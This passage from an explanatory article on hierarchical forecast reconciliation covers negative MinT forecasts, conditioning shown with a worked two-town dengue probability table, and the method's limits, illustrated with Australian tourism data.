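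MinT can also produce negative forecasts. If the base forecasts in the example were 50 for the nation, 60 for A and 0.5 for B, B's reconciled forecast would be −0.55. Wickramasuriya, Turlach and Hyndman (2022) added a rule against negative forecasts, which slightly improved accuracy at the lowest level and slightly reduced it at the top.

Another approach, conditioning, considers only outcomes that are possible. Suppose two towns each have a 20% chance of one dengue case and otherwise none, independently of each other. Their county's own forecast gives probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20% to zero, one and two cases. Conditioning multiplies the probability of each combination of town counts by the county's probability for their sum, then rescales the results to add up to 100%:

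| Cases in town 1 and town 2 | From the town forecasts | County's probability for the sum | Reconciled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 64% | 20% | 39% |
| 1 and 0 | 16% | 60% | 29% |
| 0 and 1 | 16% | 60% | 29% |
| 1 and 1 | 4% | 20% | 2% |

Each town's chance of a case rises from 20% to about 32%, and every outcome is still a whole number. The number of combinations grows very quickly as towns are added, so real applications rely on sampling.

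*Nonlinear Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation* (2026) extends both approaches to quantities that do not simply add up. A state's influenza percentage, for example, is a fixed weighted average of its counties' percentages only if each county's share of visits is known in advance. In the paper's experiments, conditioning was slightly more accurate than adjusting each draw and took much less computing time. *Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series* (2026) deals with percentages and counts, which most local disease forecasts use.

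### What reconciliation cannot supply

Reconciliation changes forecasts only when the regional ones don't add up to the national one. If the national forecast and every regional forecast are 20% too low, they still add up, so the method changes nothing. For the same reason, it would not have corrected any error that the state and national COVID-19 forecasts shared at the start of the Omicron wave.

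Reconciliation, like scaling population projections to a total, cannot show which area caused an error. In the worked example, it assigns region A four times as much of the gap as region B because A's past errors were larger. If B's forecast was the wrong one this time, only new data from B could show that.

The data needed to forecast tourism in smaller areas of Australia may not exist. Tourism Research Australia's *Tourism forecasts for Australia 2025 to 2030* gives domestic forecasts for the nation and for each state and territory. For smaller areas, the change from the National Visitor Survey to a new collection, Domestic Tourism Statistics, has interrupted some of the records. *Travel to North Coast Destination Network*, a report on one such area, has no domestic time series for this reason. The series is expected to return in March 2027, once two full years of new data are available.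 Until then, a forecaster can divide up the state forecast using the area's old share of visitors, but reconciliation cannot show whether that share has changed.
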